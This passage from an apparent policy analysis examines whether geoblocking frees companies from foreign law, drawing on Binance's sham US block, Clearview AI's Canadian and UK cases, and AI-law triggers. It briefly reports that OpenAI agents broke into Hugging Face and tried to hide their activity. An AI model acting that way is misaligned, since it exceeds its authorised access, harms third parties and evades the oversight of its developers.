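Either change would need limits. Smith argues that companies must be able to predict with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them, and warns against designing rules for social media giants when most services under the Act are nothing like them. The government estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, including 25,000 in the UK, and expected 80% of the UK providers to have fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a harmless forum abroad may block the UK because reading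 Ofcom's codes would take too long. If the block no longer ended the matter, the volunteer could still face legal risk in a country the forum doesn't serve. Parliament could avoid this by allowing conditional orders only against providers that Ofcom has already found in serious breach.

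## Crypto exchanges that kept serving countries they said they had blocked

The provider of the suicide forum closed the gaps in its block when Ofcom pointed them out. By contrast, several large cryptocurrency exchanges, which are online marketplaces for trading bitcoin and similar assets, said they had blocked Americans while helping their most valuable American customers to stay. US authorities later obtained internal messages from some of the exchanges, which show in unusual detail how a company can fake a withdrawal.

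### Why offshore exchanges said they had left

US anti-money-laundering law applies to an exchange based anywhere in the world if it does business "wholly or in substantial part within the United States". The Treasury bureau that enforces this law is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), which settled its case against the exchange Binance, lists the main duties:

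- The exchange must register with FinCEN within 180 days of opening.
- Within 90 days it must have a working programme against money laundering, with a responsible officer, staff training and an independent review.
- It must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, generally within 30 days of noticing them.

An exchange can't do much of this without knowing who its customers are, so it has to check their identities. If it offers derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of an asset, it must also register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

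Registering costs little, but identity checks drive customers away. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, knew that some people would not use the exchange if it checked their identities, according to the Justice Department's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. For years Binance let people trade after giving only an email address. It could have lawfully avoided the US rules by actually banning Americans. Instead, it tried to get k, the share of profit kept after leaving in the comply-or-leave formula, as close to 1 as it could.

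### Binance, 2017 to 2023

Binance opened in July 2017 and soon became the world's largest exchange, with more customers from the United States than from any other country. It had no geographic block for its first two years. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans, and that September it opened Binance.US, a separate exchange for them. Binance.US registered with FinCEN, offered fewer currencies and no derivatives, and handled far less trading than the main site.

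On its main site, Binance recognised American IP addresses but let visitors through if they declared that they weren't American. Until January 2021 it accepted these declarations even when its own records contradicted them. Yet in August 2019 Binance had told a state regulator that it "blocks those it determines are based in the U.S."

Binance cared most about its "VIP" customers, mainly trading firms, which brought in between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue in 2019. American users at times paid 15 to 20% of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 a single American VIP accounted for 12% of all trading on the site. Binance staff encouraged these customers to hide their location or to submit new documents in the name of an offshore company. Zhao said the aim was to reduce Binance's losses and "to make the US regulatory authorities not trouble us".

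Binance, for example, kept serving Customer A, FinCEN's name for a subsidiary of a well-known American trading firm. Customer A gave its country as "USA" when it opened its account in January 2018, and Binance never restricted the account. In October 2020 the CFTC charged BitMEX, a rival exchange, with operating illegally. That month Binance's chief compliance officer wrote that the BitMEX case had made management more cautious about American ties, then approved an exemption for Customer A the same day. In late 2021 Binance moved the customer's fee discounts to a new British Virgin Islands company owned entirely by US citizens.

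Binance also hid these customers from its own staff. In late 2020 a senior manager had the label for American users in internal reports changed from "U.S." to "UNKWN".

Binance began selling derivatives to Americans in July 2019, the same summer it was preparing to block them, according to *Binance and Its CEO, Changpeng Zhao, Agree to Pay $2.85 Billion* (2023) by the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator. The CFTC found that Binance had sabotaged its own controls because it expected to make more money by ignoring the law. Its chief compliance officer had predicted the consequences: "CFTC = civil case = pay a fine and settle".

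Binance pleaded guilty on 21 November 2023 and admitted the facts in its plea agreement, including that it had worked to keep American VIP customers after announcing the block. It neither admitted nor denied the CFTC's and FinCEN's other findings.

The Justice Department, FinCEN, the CFTC and the Treasury's sanctions office each announced a penalty, but they credited some payments against one another, so Binance owed a little over $4.3 billion in total. Zhao resigned, pleaded guilty to a separate charge and later served a four-month prison sentence. Binance had to accept two outside monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to FinCEN for five. FinCEN also required Binance to leave the United States completely, which the company had claimed to be doing since 2019. Binance could owe another $150 million if it breaks the terms.

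Binance made over $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022, though some of that came before it said it was blocking them. A company that expected to earn $1.6 billion and to pay $4.3 billion if caught would expect to come out ahead if it put the chance of being caught below about 37%. Binance's break-even point was probably higher, because American trading firms also made the exchange more attractive to other users. A large fine may therefore not deter a company that thinks regulators won't notice or will settle for a small sum.

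### BitMEX and OKX

BitMEX, registered in the Seychelles, also required only an email address. The Justice Department's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act* describes its rules against American customers as "toothless or easily overridden". Its executives knew that US residents were still trading there until at least 2018. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the penalties began with $100 million in a civil case in 2021. The three founders pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay $10 million each. The company pleaded guilty in July 2024, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025.

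OKX, also based in the Seychelles, had officially barred Americans since 2017, but its American customers made over $1 trillion in transactions from 2018 to early 2024, according to the Justice Department's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. OKX blocked American IP addresses but knew that customers could get around the block with a VPN. It did not require identity checks for new accounts until about November 2022. Even after that, an employee advised a potential American customer to give a false nationality. OKX also sponsored the Tribeca Film Festival in New York while it officially barred Americans.

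OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Finance Magnates' *OKX Pleads Guilty to Illegally Operating in the US* quotes the company as saying that most of the American fees came from "a few institutional clients". A few large clients are much easier to identify than thousands of small ones, so this detail, which OKX presumably meant as mitigation, also makes the failure harder to excuse.

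### Pardons and looser enforcement since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump pardoned BitMEX's founders, a former employee and the company that owns the exchange (Reuters, *Trump pardons BitMEX co-founders, White House official says*). A former US pardon attorney told The Intercept (2025) that they knew of no earlier case in which a president had fully pardoned a corporation. Trump pardoned Zhao that October. Fortune (2025) wrote that the administration had also cut the enforcement units at the CFTC, the securities regulator and the Justice Department, and that a Trump family crypto venture had reportedly worked with Zhao and Binance.

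Oversight of Binance's settlement may have weakened too. Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025) reported that prosecutors were discussing an early end to the Justice Department's monitorship. Weiss (2026), in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*, described a senator's effort to learn whether the Justice Department's or the Treasury's monitor was still working. News outlets had reported that Binance fired investigators who warned that over $1 billion had reached wallets linked to Iran. Binance said the firings were unrelated to those findings.

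The government has since increased its scrutiny of Binance. In May 2026 the Treasury asked the exchange for records and interviews with employees, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). In September the Justice Department said companies had used Binance to move $1.5 billion to Iran, according to Bonk's *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto* (2026). A month later the department confirmed it was reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) notes that nobody at Binance faces charges and that the review could end without any.

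These inquiries mostly concern sanctions on Iran, so they give little evidence of how the United States would now treat an exchange whose main offence was keeping American customers. An exchange that chose to keep them today would probably expect a smaller penalty than Binance paid, and might hope for a pardon.

### How to tell a genuine block from a false one

The official documents in these cases return to the same four questions.

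| | Binance | BitMEX | OKX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company know? | Its own reports counted American users | Executives knew US residents were trading | It knew VPNs defeated its block |
| What did it earn from blocked customers? | Over $1.6 billion in profit, partly before the block | It sought US revenue, according to prosecutors | Hundreds of millions of dollars in fees and profits |
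| Did it check identities? | Not for all new users until August 2021, or existing ones until May 2022 | Only an email address | Optional for new accounts until late 2022 |
| Did staff help people get around the block? | Yes, with Zhao's approval | Policies were easily overridden | Yes, on some occasions |

This is not an official legal test. All three companies pleaded guilty, so no trial established how good a block has to be.

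The clearest sign of a false block is staff encouraging customers to get around it, and Ofcom bars services from promoting ways around their blocks. Revenue is probably the most useful sign for a regulator, because it is hard to fake for long. A real block should make income from the blocked country fall sharply. At Binance, trading by Americans kept rising until mid-2021, two years after the announcement, and FinCEN said that Customer A's increase in late 2021 should not have happened under a working block.

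In a civil case, FinCEN only has to show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, so an exchange that deliberately doesn't ask where its customers live can still be liable. This is stricter than Ofcom's approach to VPN users. An exchange has a legal duty to know its customers, while a forum can usually let people post under a nickname.

The regulator also needs to define who counts as a blocked customer. In 2022 Binance changed its definition of an American user because the old one would have forced it to drop VIP customers. KuCoin, another exchange, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $300 million. The *U.S. v. KuCoin Plea Agreement and Attachments* (2025) includes its own definition, which begins with the identity documents that customers had given the company.

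### Why the United States could punish them

The simplest reason the United States could punish these companies is that they had not really left. Binance employed more than 100 people in the country, including senior executives. It also worked with an American financial institution to offer a digital token tied to the dollar, with over $23 billion in circulation in November 2022. The cases therefore don't show that the United States can punish a company that has left completely.

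Dollars gave the American authorities more leverage, because customers want to turn their crypto into ordinary money, often dollars, and large dollar payments generally pass through banks that answer to US regulators. BitMEX lied to a bank about the purpose of a subsidiary to move millions of dollars through the US financial system. Binance's in-house trading desk was wary of dollars, and told Customer A that the desk would face "certain legal risk" if it put dollars on the website.

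Prosecutors could also threaten executives with prison. Zhao lived outside the United States but entered his plea in person in federal court in Washington State. A founder who stays away has to avoid every country that might extradite him, which makes running an international company difficult.

An exchange works well only if someone is always ready to buy and sell. American trading firms did much of this for Binance and OKX, so the exchanges needed them for more than their fees. One such firm made over $1 trillion in transactions on OKX, which couldn't easily replace it with thousands of people trading small amounts.

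Most regulators have much weaker versions of these advantages. Ofcom, for instance, could not use banks or criminal charges against the suicide forum's provider. In the Binance case, the United States also had help from regulators in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Singapore and the UK, whom the CFTC thanked.

### What happened to customers

Many Americans did not move to Binance.US, the exchange that Binance had opened for them. It had fewer products and much less trading than Binance's main site, where Binance kept over a million American users. People are less likely to accept a compliant substitute if it is visibly worse and they can still use the original.

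Customers are harder to trace in other cases, such as after China banned crypto trading in 2021 or Binance left Canada in 2023. An exchange's total trading volume doesn't show where its customers live. Outsiders can estimate this from web traffic, but VPNs distort it. The American figures are better because investigators saw Binance's internal records, although those records had been altered.

Customers who stay on an offshore exchange may give up legal protection for their money. FTX, an exchange run from the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 after passing billions of dollars of customers' funds to a trading firm that its founder also owned. Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their assets again from February 2023, because Japanese rules had made it keep those assets separate. Most customers of the main exchange waited until 2025 or later, and the bankruptcy valued their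 crypto at the low prices of November 2022. FTX's separate company for Americans also went bankrupt. A local company therefore gives customers little protection unless rules limit what it can do with their money.

The anti-money-laundering duties that Binance avoided mainly protect other people. Criminals used Binance to move the proceeds of ransomware and online scams. Binance's system also matched buyers and sellers without regard to sanctions, which caused over $898 million in trades between Americans and people living in Iran.

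In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance. By 23 November, the US government had helped freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). An exchange that may need such help has some reason to stay on good terms with the US government, even if it serves no Americans.

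American pressure probably led crypto exchanges to check the identities of customers outside the United States. Binance began requiring identity checks from all its users in August 2021, and OKX did so for new accounts about 15 months later. An exchange can't reliably exclude Americans without checking everyone. Other governments were also pressing exchanges to check identities, so American pressure wasn't the only cause. Geoblocks usually leave the service unchanged for people outside the blocked country, but enforcing the exclusion of Americans changed it for everyone else.

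### Which of these levers would work on AI companies

For AI companies, payment firms are the closest counterpart to the banks. A company that sells subscriptions needs its customers' cards processed, and the big card networks do business almost everywhere, so even a small country has a local company it can order to cut off payments. This would do much less harm to a free service.

Cloud hosts matter because serving a large model to millions of people takes a lot of specialised computing power, which many smaller AI companies rent. The largest developers have their own data centres. The biggest hosts are mostly American, so an order from the US government would reach further than one from the Italian government. A host can also refuse to act if its own government supports the AI company.

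Apple and Google can remove an app in one country without affecting it elsewhere. This is probably the easiest measure for a national regulator to use, but people can still reach the website. None of the three works on a model that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers.

An exchange needs the dollar even to serve customers who have never been to the United States, and AI has no exact equivalent. Unlike an exchange, a chatbot also doesn't get worse for German users when American users leave, except through lost revenue. An AI company can therefore fully leave a country more easily than Binance could, and has less reason to pretend it has left.

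AI executives would not automatically face the threat of prison either. Running an unlicensed money-transmitting business is a crime in the United States, whereas the EU AI Act relies on fines for developers of general-purpose models. A government that wanted to threaten AI executives with prison would first have to create a criminal offence.

The four questions apply fairly well to AI companies, although these companies seldom have the same legal duty to identify their customers. Resale of AI access can hide users much as brokers hid customers from OKX. But a company that sells subscriptions directly has billing records. If it keeps charging thousands of Italian cards after announcing that it has left Italy, it will struggle to argue that it didn't know it still had customers there.

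## Clearview AI and legal duties that continue after withdrawal

Binance got into legal trouble because it kept American customers it claimed to have blocked. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, did stop selling to Canadians in 2020, but Canadian regulators still ordered it to change how it treats people in Canada. Courts have upheld two of those orders. Clearview mostly affects people who have never used it, unlike a chatbot or an exchange.

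### Why the processing continues without local customers

Clearview's software searches public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube and copies the faces it finds, along with the title and link of each page. It converts every face into a vector, a set of numbers based on detailed measurements. A client, usually a police force, uploads a photo of an unknown person and gets back the stored images whose vectors match, with links to their sources. The database held over three billion images in 2017 and 30 billion in 2023, according to *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), a decision of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia.

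Clearview collects photos of people regardless of where they live. Suppose a woman in Vancouver appears in a photo on a public page. If Clearview refuses Canadian clients, the Vancouver police can't use its software to identify her, but a police force in Texas still can. Clearview has still copied her face, and it stores the data indefinitely.

### Canada: the departure of 2020 and the orders that followed

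Four Canadian privacy commissioners, one federal and three provincial, began a joint investigation of Clearview AI in early 2020. Canada was then Clearview's biggest market outside the United States, and more than 30 police agencies there had used the software, according to The Next Web (2020). In July, Clearview told the commissioners that it would leave the Canadian market. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Clearview AI ceases offering its facial recognition technology in Canada* (2020) says that this included indefinitely suspending its contract with the national police, its last Canadian client. The commissioners kept the investigation open, partly because Clearview still held Canadians' data.

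Their February 2021 report recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting the faces of people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview answered that it had already left, and that the other two recommendations were unjustified and impossible to follow. That December, British Columbia's commissioner issued a binding order based on the recommendations, but the order required only "best efforts" on collection and deletion. Alberta and Quebec issued similar orders.

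In British Columbia, Clearview argued that a company must be able to leave a place whose rules it dislikes, and that a province has no authority over a company that no longer does business there. The Court of Appeal rejected this in February 2026, holding that a regulator can still issue orders about what a company did before it left, including orders that restrict its future conduct. Clearview had no customers in the province after July 2020, so for that period the court needed another "real and substantial connection". It found one in Clearview's scraping of images of faces. Clearview's business depended on collecting these images from everywhere, and the company said it couldn't exclude British Columbia. The court concluded that access to the province was essential to Clearview's operation.

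Clearview objected that, on this reasoning, a company anywhere in the world would fall under provincial law after collecting one photo of one British Columbian. The court replied that it was dealing with systematic collection of billions of images, not incidental contact. This is a fair answer to Clearview, but it leaves unclear when a smaller scraper would fall under the law. Clearview also warned that many regulators could make competing demands. The court relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling on securities fraud, which had accepted that several regulators may act against the same scheme.

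Clearview told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not exclude the province using steps similar to those it had taken in Illinois. It never explained why, and its actions in Illinois made the claim hard to believe. Facing lawsuits there, it had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to keep those it already had out of clients' searches. Its methods included skipping photos whose location data pointed to Illinois and websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. Such filters geoblock data instead of users, and they work much less well because faces have no IP addresses and many photos online carry no location data.

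Alberta's Court of King's Bench had upheld that province's order in May 2025. The judge wrote that the rule of law would mean little if a company under investigation could escape the consequences "by leaving the jurisdiction", a passage that British Columbia's court later quoted. McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) explains that the judge also found that parts of Alberta's privacy law violated freedom of expression, because the law's consent rule was broad enough to cover ordinary search engines, which also copy public pages without asking the people in them. The judge still upheld the order because the commissioner had separately found that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable.

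Both cases have continued. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), the Alberta commissioner's case record, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling.

### The United Kingdom: from a £7.5 million fine to the Court of Appeal

The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. By then Clearview no longer offered its service to British organisations. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Clearview has no presence in the UK and no British police clients.

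Article 3 of the GDPR, which the UK version largely copies, covers a company with no local establishment if it offers goods or services to people in the territory or if its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour there. A geoblock deals with the first situation, but the Clearview case is about the second.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal set the fine aside. It accepted that the processing related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that the regulation did not cover it because Clearview worked only for foreign law enforcement and security agencies and their contractors, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) describes. None of these clients were in the UK or the EU. Leaving the British market had therefore helped Clearview's defence, since even one British client would have made it harder to argue that all of its work was for foreign states.

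The Upper Tribunal reversed the result on 6 October 2025. Its official summary, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), gives three main findings:

- The exclusion for activities outside EU law covers only matters that member states have kept for themselves. A private company doesn't gain the exclusion because its clients are governments.
- Monitoring includes automated collection, sorting and storage of data with a view to possible later profiling. Nobody has to be actively watching.
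- A company is covered if its processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as a police force that buys searches.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal without reinstating the fine. The First-tier Tribunal must now accept that the Commissioner had jurisdiction and decide whether Clearview broke the law.

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the charity Privacy International argued Clearview must lose if the court finds that the company itself monitors people. If only its clients monitor people, the court may have to decide whether services to foreign states are exempt. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone and says a deletion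 order could end its business.

If Clearview can't tell British faces from others, it would have to delete far more than the British ones to obey the order in full. Blocking users by country doesn't separate the faces in a database by country, so one country's rule could in principle force a change everywhere, as in Bradford's account of the Brussels effect. In the comply-or-leave formula, C could be close to the value of the whole company, which is more than any single foreign market would be worth to Clearview.

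### What Clearview has paid and obeyed

So far the orders have had little practical effect. Clearview has stayed out of the Canadian market, but it had left before anyone ordered it to. It has not shown that it deleted the facial data of people in British Columbia or Alberta. Clearview is still challenging the UK fine, so it doesn't have to pay it yet.

Regulators in the EU have fined Clearview more than the UK did. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million. Together the fines come to almost €96 million. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said the company had no customers or place of business in the EU. Clearview did not object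 to the decision, so it lost the right to appeal.

There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. As with Ofcom and the suicide forum, a regulator that wins on jurisdiction still has to find assets to seize. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* makes the same point about the UK case.

European authorities and campaigners have therefore started looking for ways to hold individuals liable. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. A conviction might at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, though this would be weaker pressure than American prosecutors put on Binance's founder. The Dutch authority also warned local organisations that they could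 be fined for using Clearview, but this only helps to keep the company out of the market.

American law has had mixed results too. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a settlement that would have given people in Clearview's database a stake in the company. The court called the settlement's benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

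### Rules for users and rules for bystanders

The Clearview litigation illustrates the difference between two kinds of rule that a single law often contains. A user-protecting rule protects people when they use a service, as an age check on a chatbot does. If the provider blocks a whole country, the only users left to protect there are those who get around the block, and the duty usually ends. A bystander-protecting rule protects people whom the service affects whether or not they use it. The woman in Vancouver needs that protection just as much after Clearview has dropped its last Canadian client.

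However, whether a rule still applies after a company blocks a country's users depends on its trigger, the fact that brings a company under the law, rather than on the rule's purpose. A law can aim to protect bystanders and still apply only to companies with local users. The UK's Online Safety Act partly works this way for people shown in intimate images, since Ofcom stops pursuing a site that blocks British viewers.

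The laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, use several different triggers.

| Rule | What brings a foreign company under it | Would blocking local users end the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, services | Offering goods or services to people in the EU | Generally yes, except for past conduct and data it still holds from those users |
| GDPR, monitoring | Processing related to monitoring people's behaviour in the EU | No |
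| GDPR, establishment | Processing in the context of an EU office's activities | No, as long as the office is involved |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Usually yes; disputed for models used internally |
| AI Act, AI systems | Output used in the EU | Not if clients elsewhere send the output there |
| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model | No, at least for a developer in California |
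| New York's RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model partly in New York | Only if none of this happens there |

### Chatbots under the GDPR

Chatbot developers also collect data about people who never use their products, because the web pages used for training contain names, photos and personal stories. In the Italian case, the Garante made OpenAI give non-users a notice and a right to object. Blocking Europeans might not free OpenAI from such demands, because it now has an Irish subsidiary and the GDPR would still cover any processing connected with that subsidiary's activities.

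A developer with no European office has a better chance, but it would have to argue that training a language model isn't monitoring. That seems plausible for most training, which is meant to find patterns in language rather than build a profile of anyone. But the Upper Tribunal reads "monitoring" broadly, and its reading of "related to" may matter more. Suppose an American developer sells an AI agent to a background-check firm, which uses it to track what people in Leeds post online. If the developer handles those people's data, it could fall under the UK GDPR because of its client's monitoring, even if neither company has a British customer. No court has yet ruled on such a case.

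### The AI Act, and models never sold in the EU

The EU AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. This describes Clearview's business almost exactly, but the ban may not apply to the company. Article 2 of the Act covers foreign providers that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, and foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU. If Clearview scrapes from the United States and sends its results to American police, it appears to fall outside both groups. The older GDPR reaches further than the AI Act on this point.

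The output rule covers some companies that have no European users. If a firm in Singapore uses AI to score job applicants for an employer in Paris and emails the scores there, the Act applies even if the firm blocks every European visitor to its website. Recital 22, part of the Act's introductory text, refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, so a provider is unlikely to be covered just because someone in Chicago forwards a chatbot's answer to someone in Warsaw.

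The output rule applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications. The duties for general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, apply only if the provider places a model on the EU market. Systemic risks include harm to public safety, so the duties protect bystanders, but a company can usually avoid these duties by not supplying the model in the EU.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU and another company builds it into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a business that may know very little about how the model was trained. Meta's licence for Llama 4 may not be a clear enough exclusion, because it lets European consumers use products that contain the model.

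The question of whether the Act also covers models that a company never releases became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The textual argument for covering such models starts from recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for third parties and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the Act can cover models used internally in other ways, and the Commission's guidelines take a similar view. The Act might therefore cover a model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe, even though no one in Europe can use the model itself.

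There are serious objections to this argument:

- Recitals help to interpret a law but can't create duties that its articles leave out. The articles define placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the *EU* market. A model that never leaves a company's servers in California is hard to fit into that definition.
- The Act's research exemption may cover the Hugging Face intrusion. A regulator could answer that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's systems were certainly real, but the drafters had planned trials in mind and not escapes.
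- A developer can't easily tell in advance when an internal model will affect the rights of someone in Europe. If any such effect were enough, the Act could cover almost every powerful model in the world.

The argument is strongest for a company that uses an unreleased model to build or run products it sells in the EU. If the company withdrew from the EU completely, the only remaining basis for applying the Act would be the model's effect on Europeans' rights, and only a bold court would find that sufficient. Blocking Europe would therefore probably end the duty in the case where Europeans have the least say over the model.

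### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and it doesn't limit the victims to Californians.

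These definitions don't require a developer to have users in California. If OpenAI blocked everyone in the state, it would still have to produce the framework and the reports. The law doesn't specify how it applies to a developer with no connection to California, such as a Chinese laboratory that blocks Americans. That developer could argue that the US constitution limits how far one state can regulate conduct elsewhere, and having no Californian customers would strengthen its case.

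New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but covers only frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Several leading developers have engineers in New York City, so blocking New Yorkers wouldn't exempt them from the law. A developer with no staff, servers or customers in the state could probably stay outside it.

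Both states, but especially California, have power over AI companies because the companies work there. To escape it, a company would have to move people and possibly computers, which is much slower and more expensive than changing a list of blocked countries. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate at home, so their power depends on their value as a market.

### Harm that crosses a geoblock

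A block can reduce harm that reaches people through their own use of a service, as the UK's experience with the suicide forum suggests, but it does almost nothing to prevent harm that a model or its users cause from elsewhere. If a developer blocks the EU to avoid testing its model for hacking ability, an attacker in Brazil can still use that model against a hospital in Lyon. The block only affects attackers inside the EU, and those skilled enough to hack a hospital can presumably use a VPN to get around it.

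If a developer loses control of a model, the model may harm organisations whether or not they are the developer's customers. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents, lasted two days and included attempts to hide the agents' activity, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026).

For these risks, a country can be worse off after a company withdraws. Its residents lose the product but remain exposed to the danger, and its regulator loses its best way to demand tests and safeguards. So while geoblocking is a tolerable result for a pornography site without age checks, it is a bad one for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

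Lawmakers could extend the triggers, for instance to cover any model that poses a serious risk to people in the territory, wherever it runs. Clearview's unpaid fines show how hard such a rule could be to enforce, but Clearview may be an unusually hard case because it has no known assets in the EU. Large AI developers have subsidiaries, staff and business partners in many countries, and most would like to keep selling there. Regulators could therefore put more pressure on them than on Clearview, provided they hadn't already given up those interests. A rule that protects every bystander from every foreign service could also catch a lot of harmless activity, which is the problem the Alberta judge found.

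Ordinary law already protects some bystanders. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and violations of unfair competition law. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over an industry-wide problem. A nuisance claim doesn't require the victim to be a customer, so a geoblock would be no defence. But the suit came four months after the attack, whereas duties to test and secure a model are supposed to apply before anyone gets hurt.

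## Where users of adult sites went when sites blocked US states

The best measurements of what users do after a block come from American pornography sites. On 1 January 2023 Louisiana began requiring these sites to check that their visitors were adults. Another 24 states have followed, and the 25 states hold more than 40% of the US population (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026, *Papers, Please*). Most of the laws cover any site where at least a third of the material is pornographic. Sites can check a government ID or a payment card, or estimate a visitor's age from their face, but a box marked "I am over 18" isn't enough.

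Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone, including adults, in 23 of the 25 states. It stayed open in Louisiana, where an outside firm checks ages, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law doesn't cover it. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is Canadian, and the other two sites share a Czech owner, so distance from American courts can't explain the difference. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suggest that Pornhub's fame and an earlier scandal over videos of child abuse made open defiance riskier for it. Lawsuits also mattered, since Pornhub stayed open in Texas for months after a court let the state's law take effect, then left in March 2024, 17 days after the attorney general sued Aylo.

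The blocks created a natural experiment for economists, a situation in which events expose some people to a change but not other, similar people. The blocks began on different dates in different states, and two popular substitutes remained available throughout.

### What the browsing records show

Brown and colleagues used 2022 to 2024 data on about 555,000 computers and phones from Comscore, a firm that rewards people for installing software that records which websites they visit. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's home area, whatever its IP address. A Texan who reaches Pornhub through a server in Illinois still counts as a Texan, so the researchers could detect circumvention, which most other studies can't do.

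Brown and colleagues tracked the minutes that devices spent on adult sites in each of the first 15 states, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. They used difference-in-differences, as in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT block, comparing each state with states where Pornhub stayed open throughout that period. They then pooled the 15 results.

By the second month, time on Pornhub had fallen by 54%. Time on XVideos and XNXX had risen, and total time on adult sites had fallen by 8%. To see where the time went, Brown and colleagues classed each of the 25 most popular sites as compliant if it checked ages or blocked the state, and non-compliant if it did neither.

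| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Was already at non-compliant sites and stayed there | 2.29 | 50 |
| Continued at compliant sites, presumably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
| Moved from compliant to non-compliant sites | 0.49 | 10 |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10 |

Most of the viewing that escaped the law was the 50 hours at sites that ignored it, which users could keep visiting without doing anything differently. Almost all of the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the 200,000 or so smaller adult sites in the data, which gives little support to the common fear that a block sends people to the worst sites on the internet.

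The study has some large gaps. It includes no minors and doesn't capture private browsing, which many people presumably use to visit adult sites. It also stops eight weeks after each block, so it can't show whether people later found substitutes or lost interest.

### How much of the 30 hours was VPN use

Comscore doesn't record whether a VPN is running, so Brown and colleagues treated all the time people still spent at compliant sites as circumvention. They argue that accidental visits to Pornhub's block page can't explain much of it, because such visits would have faded as people learned about the block. The argument is reasonable, but their estimate of 30 hours is probably still too high.

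Brown and colleagues' figures imply that only about 14 of the 30 hours were on Pornhub. The other 16 were on smaller compliant sites, where time spent fell by just over a fifth. Some of these sites checked ages instead of blocking, and the method counts an adult who passed a check as someone who got around it. Brown and colleagues consider this unimportant because Pornhub dominated the compliant group, but Pornhub accounted for only 59% of the group's time. They also classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, so the compliant group may include sites that were still open to everyone in 2024.

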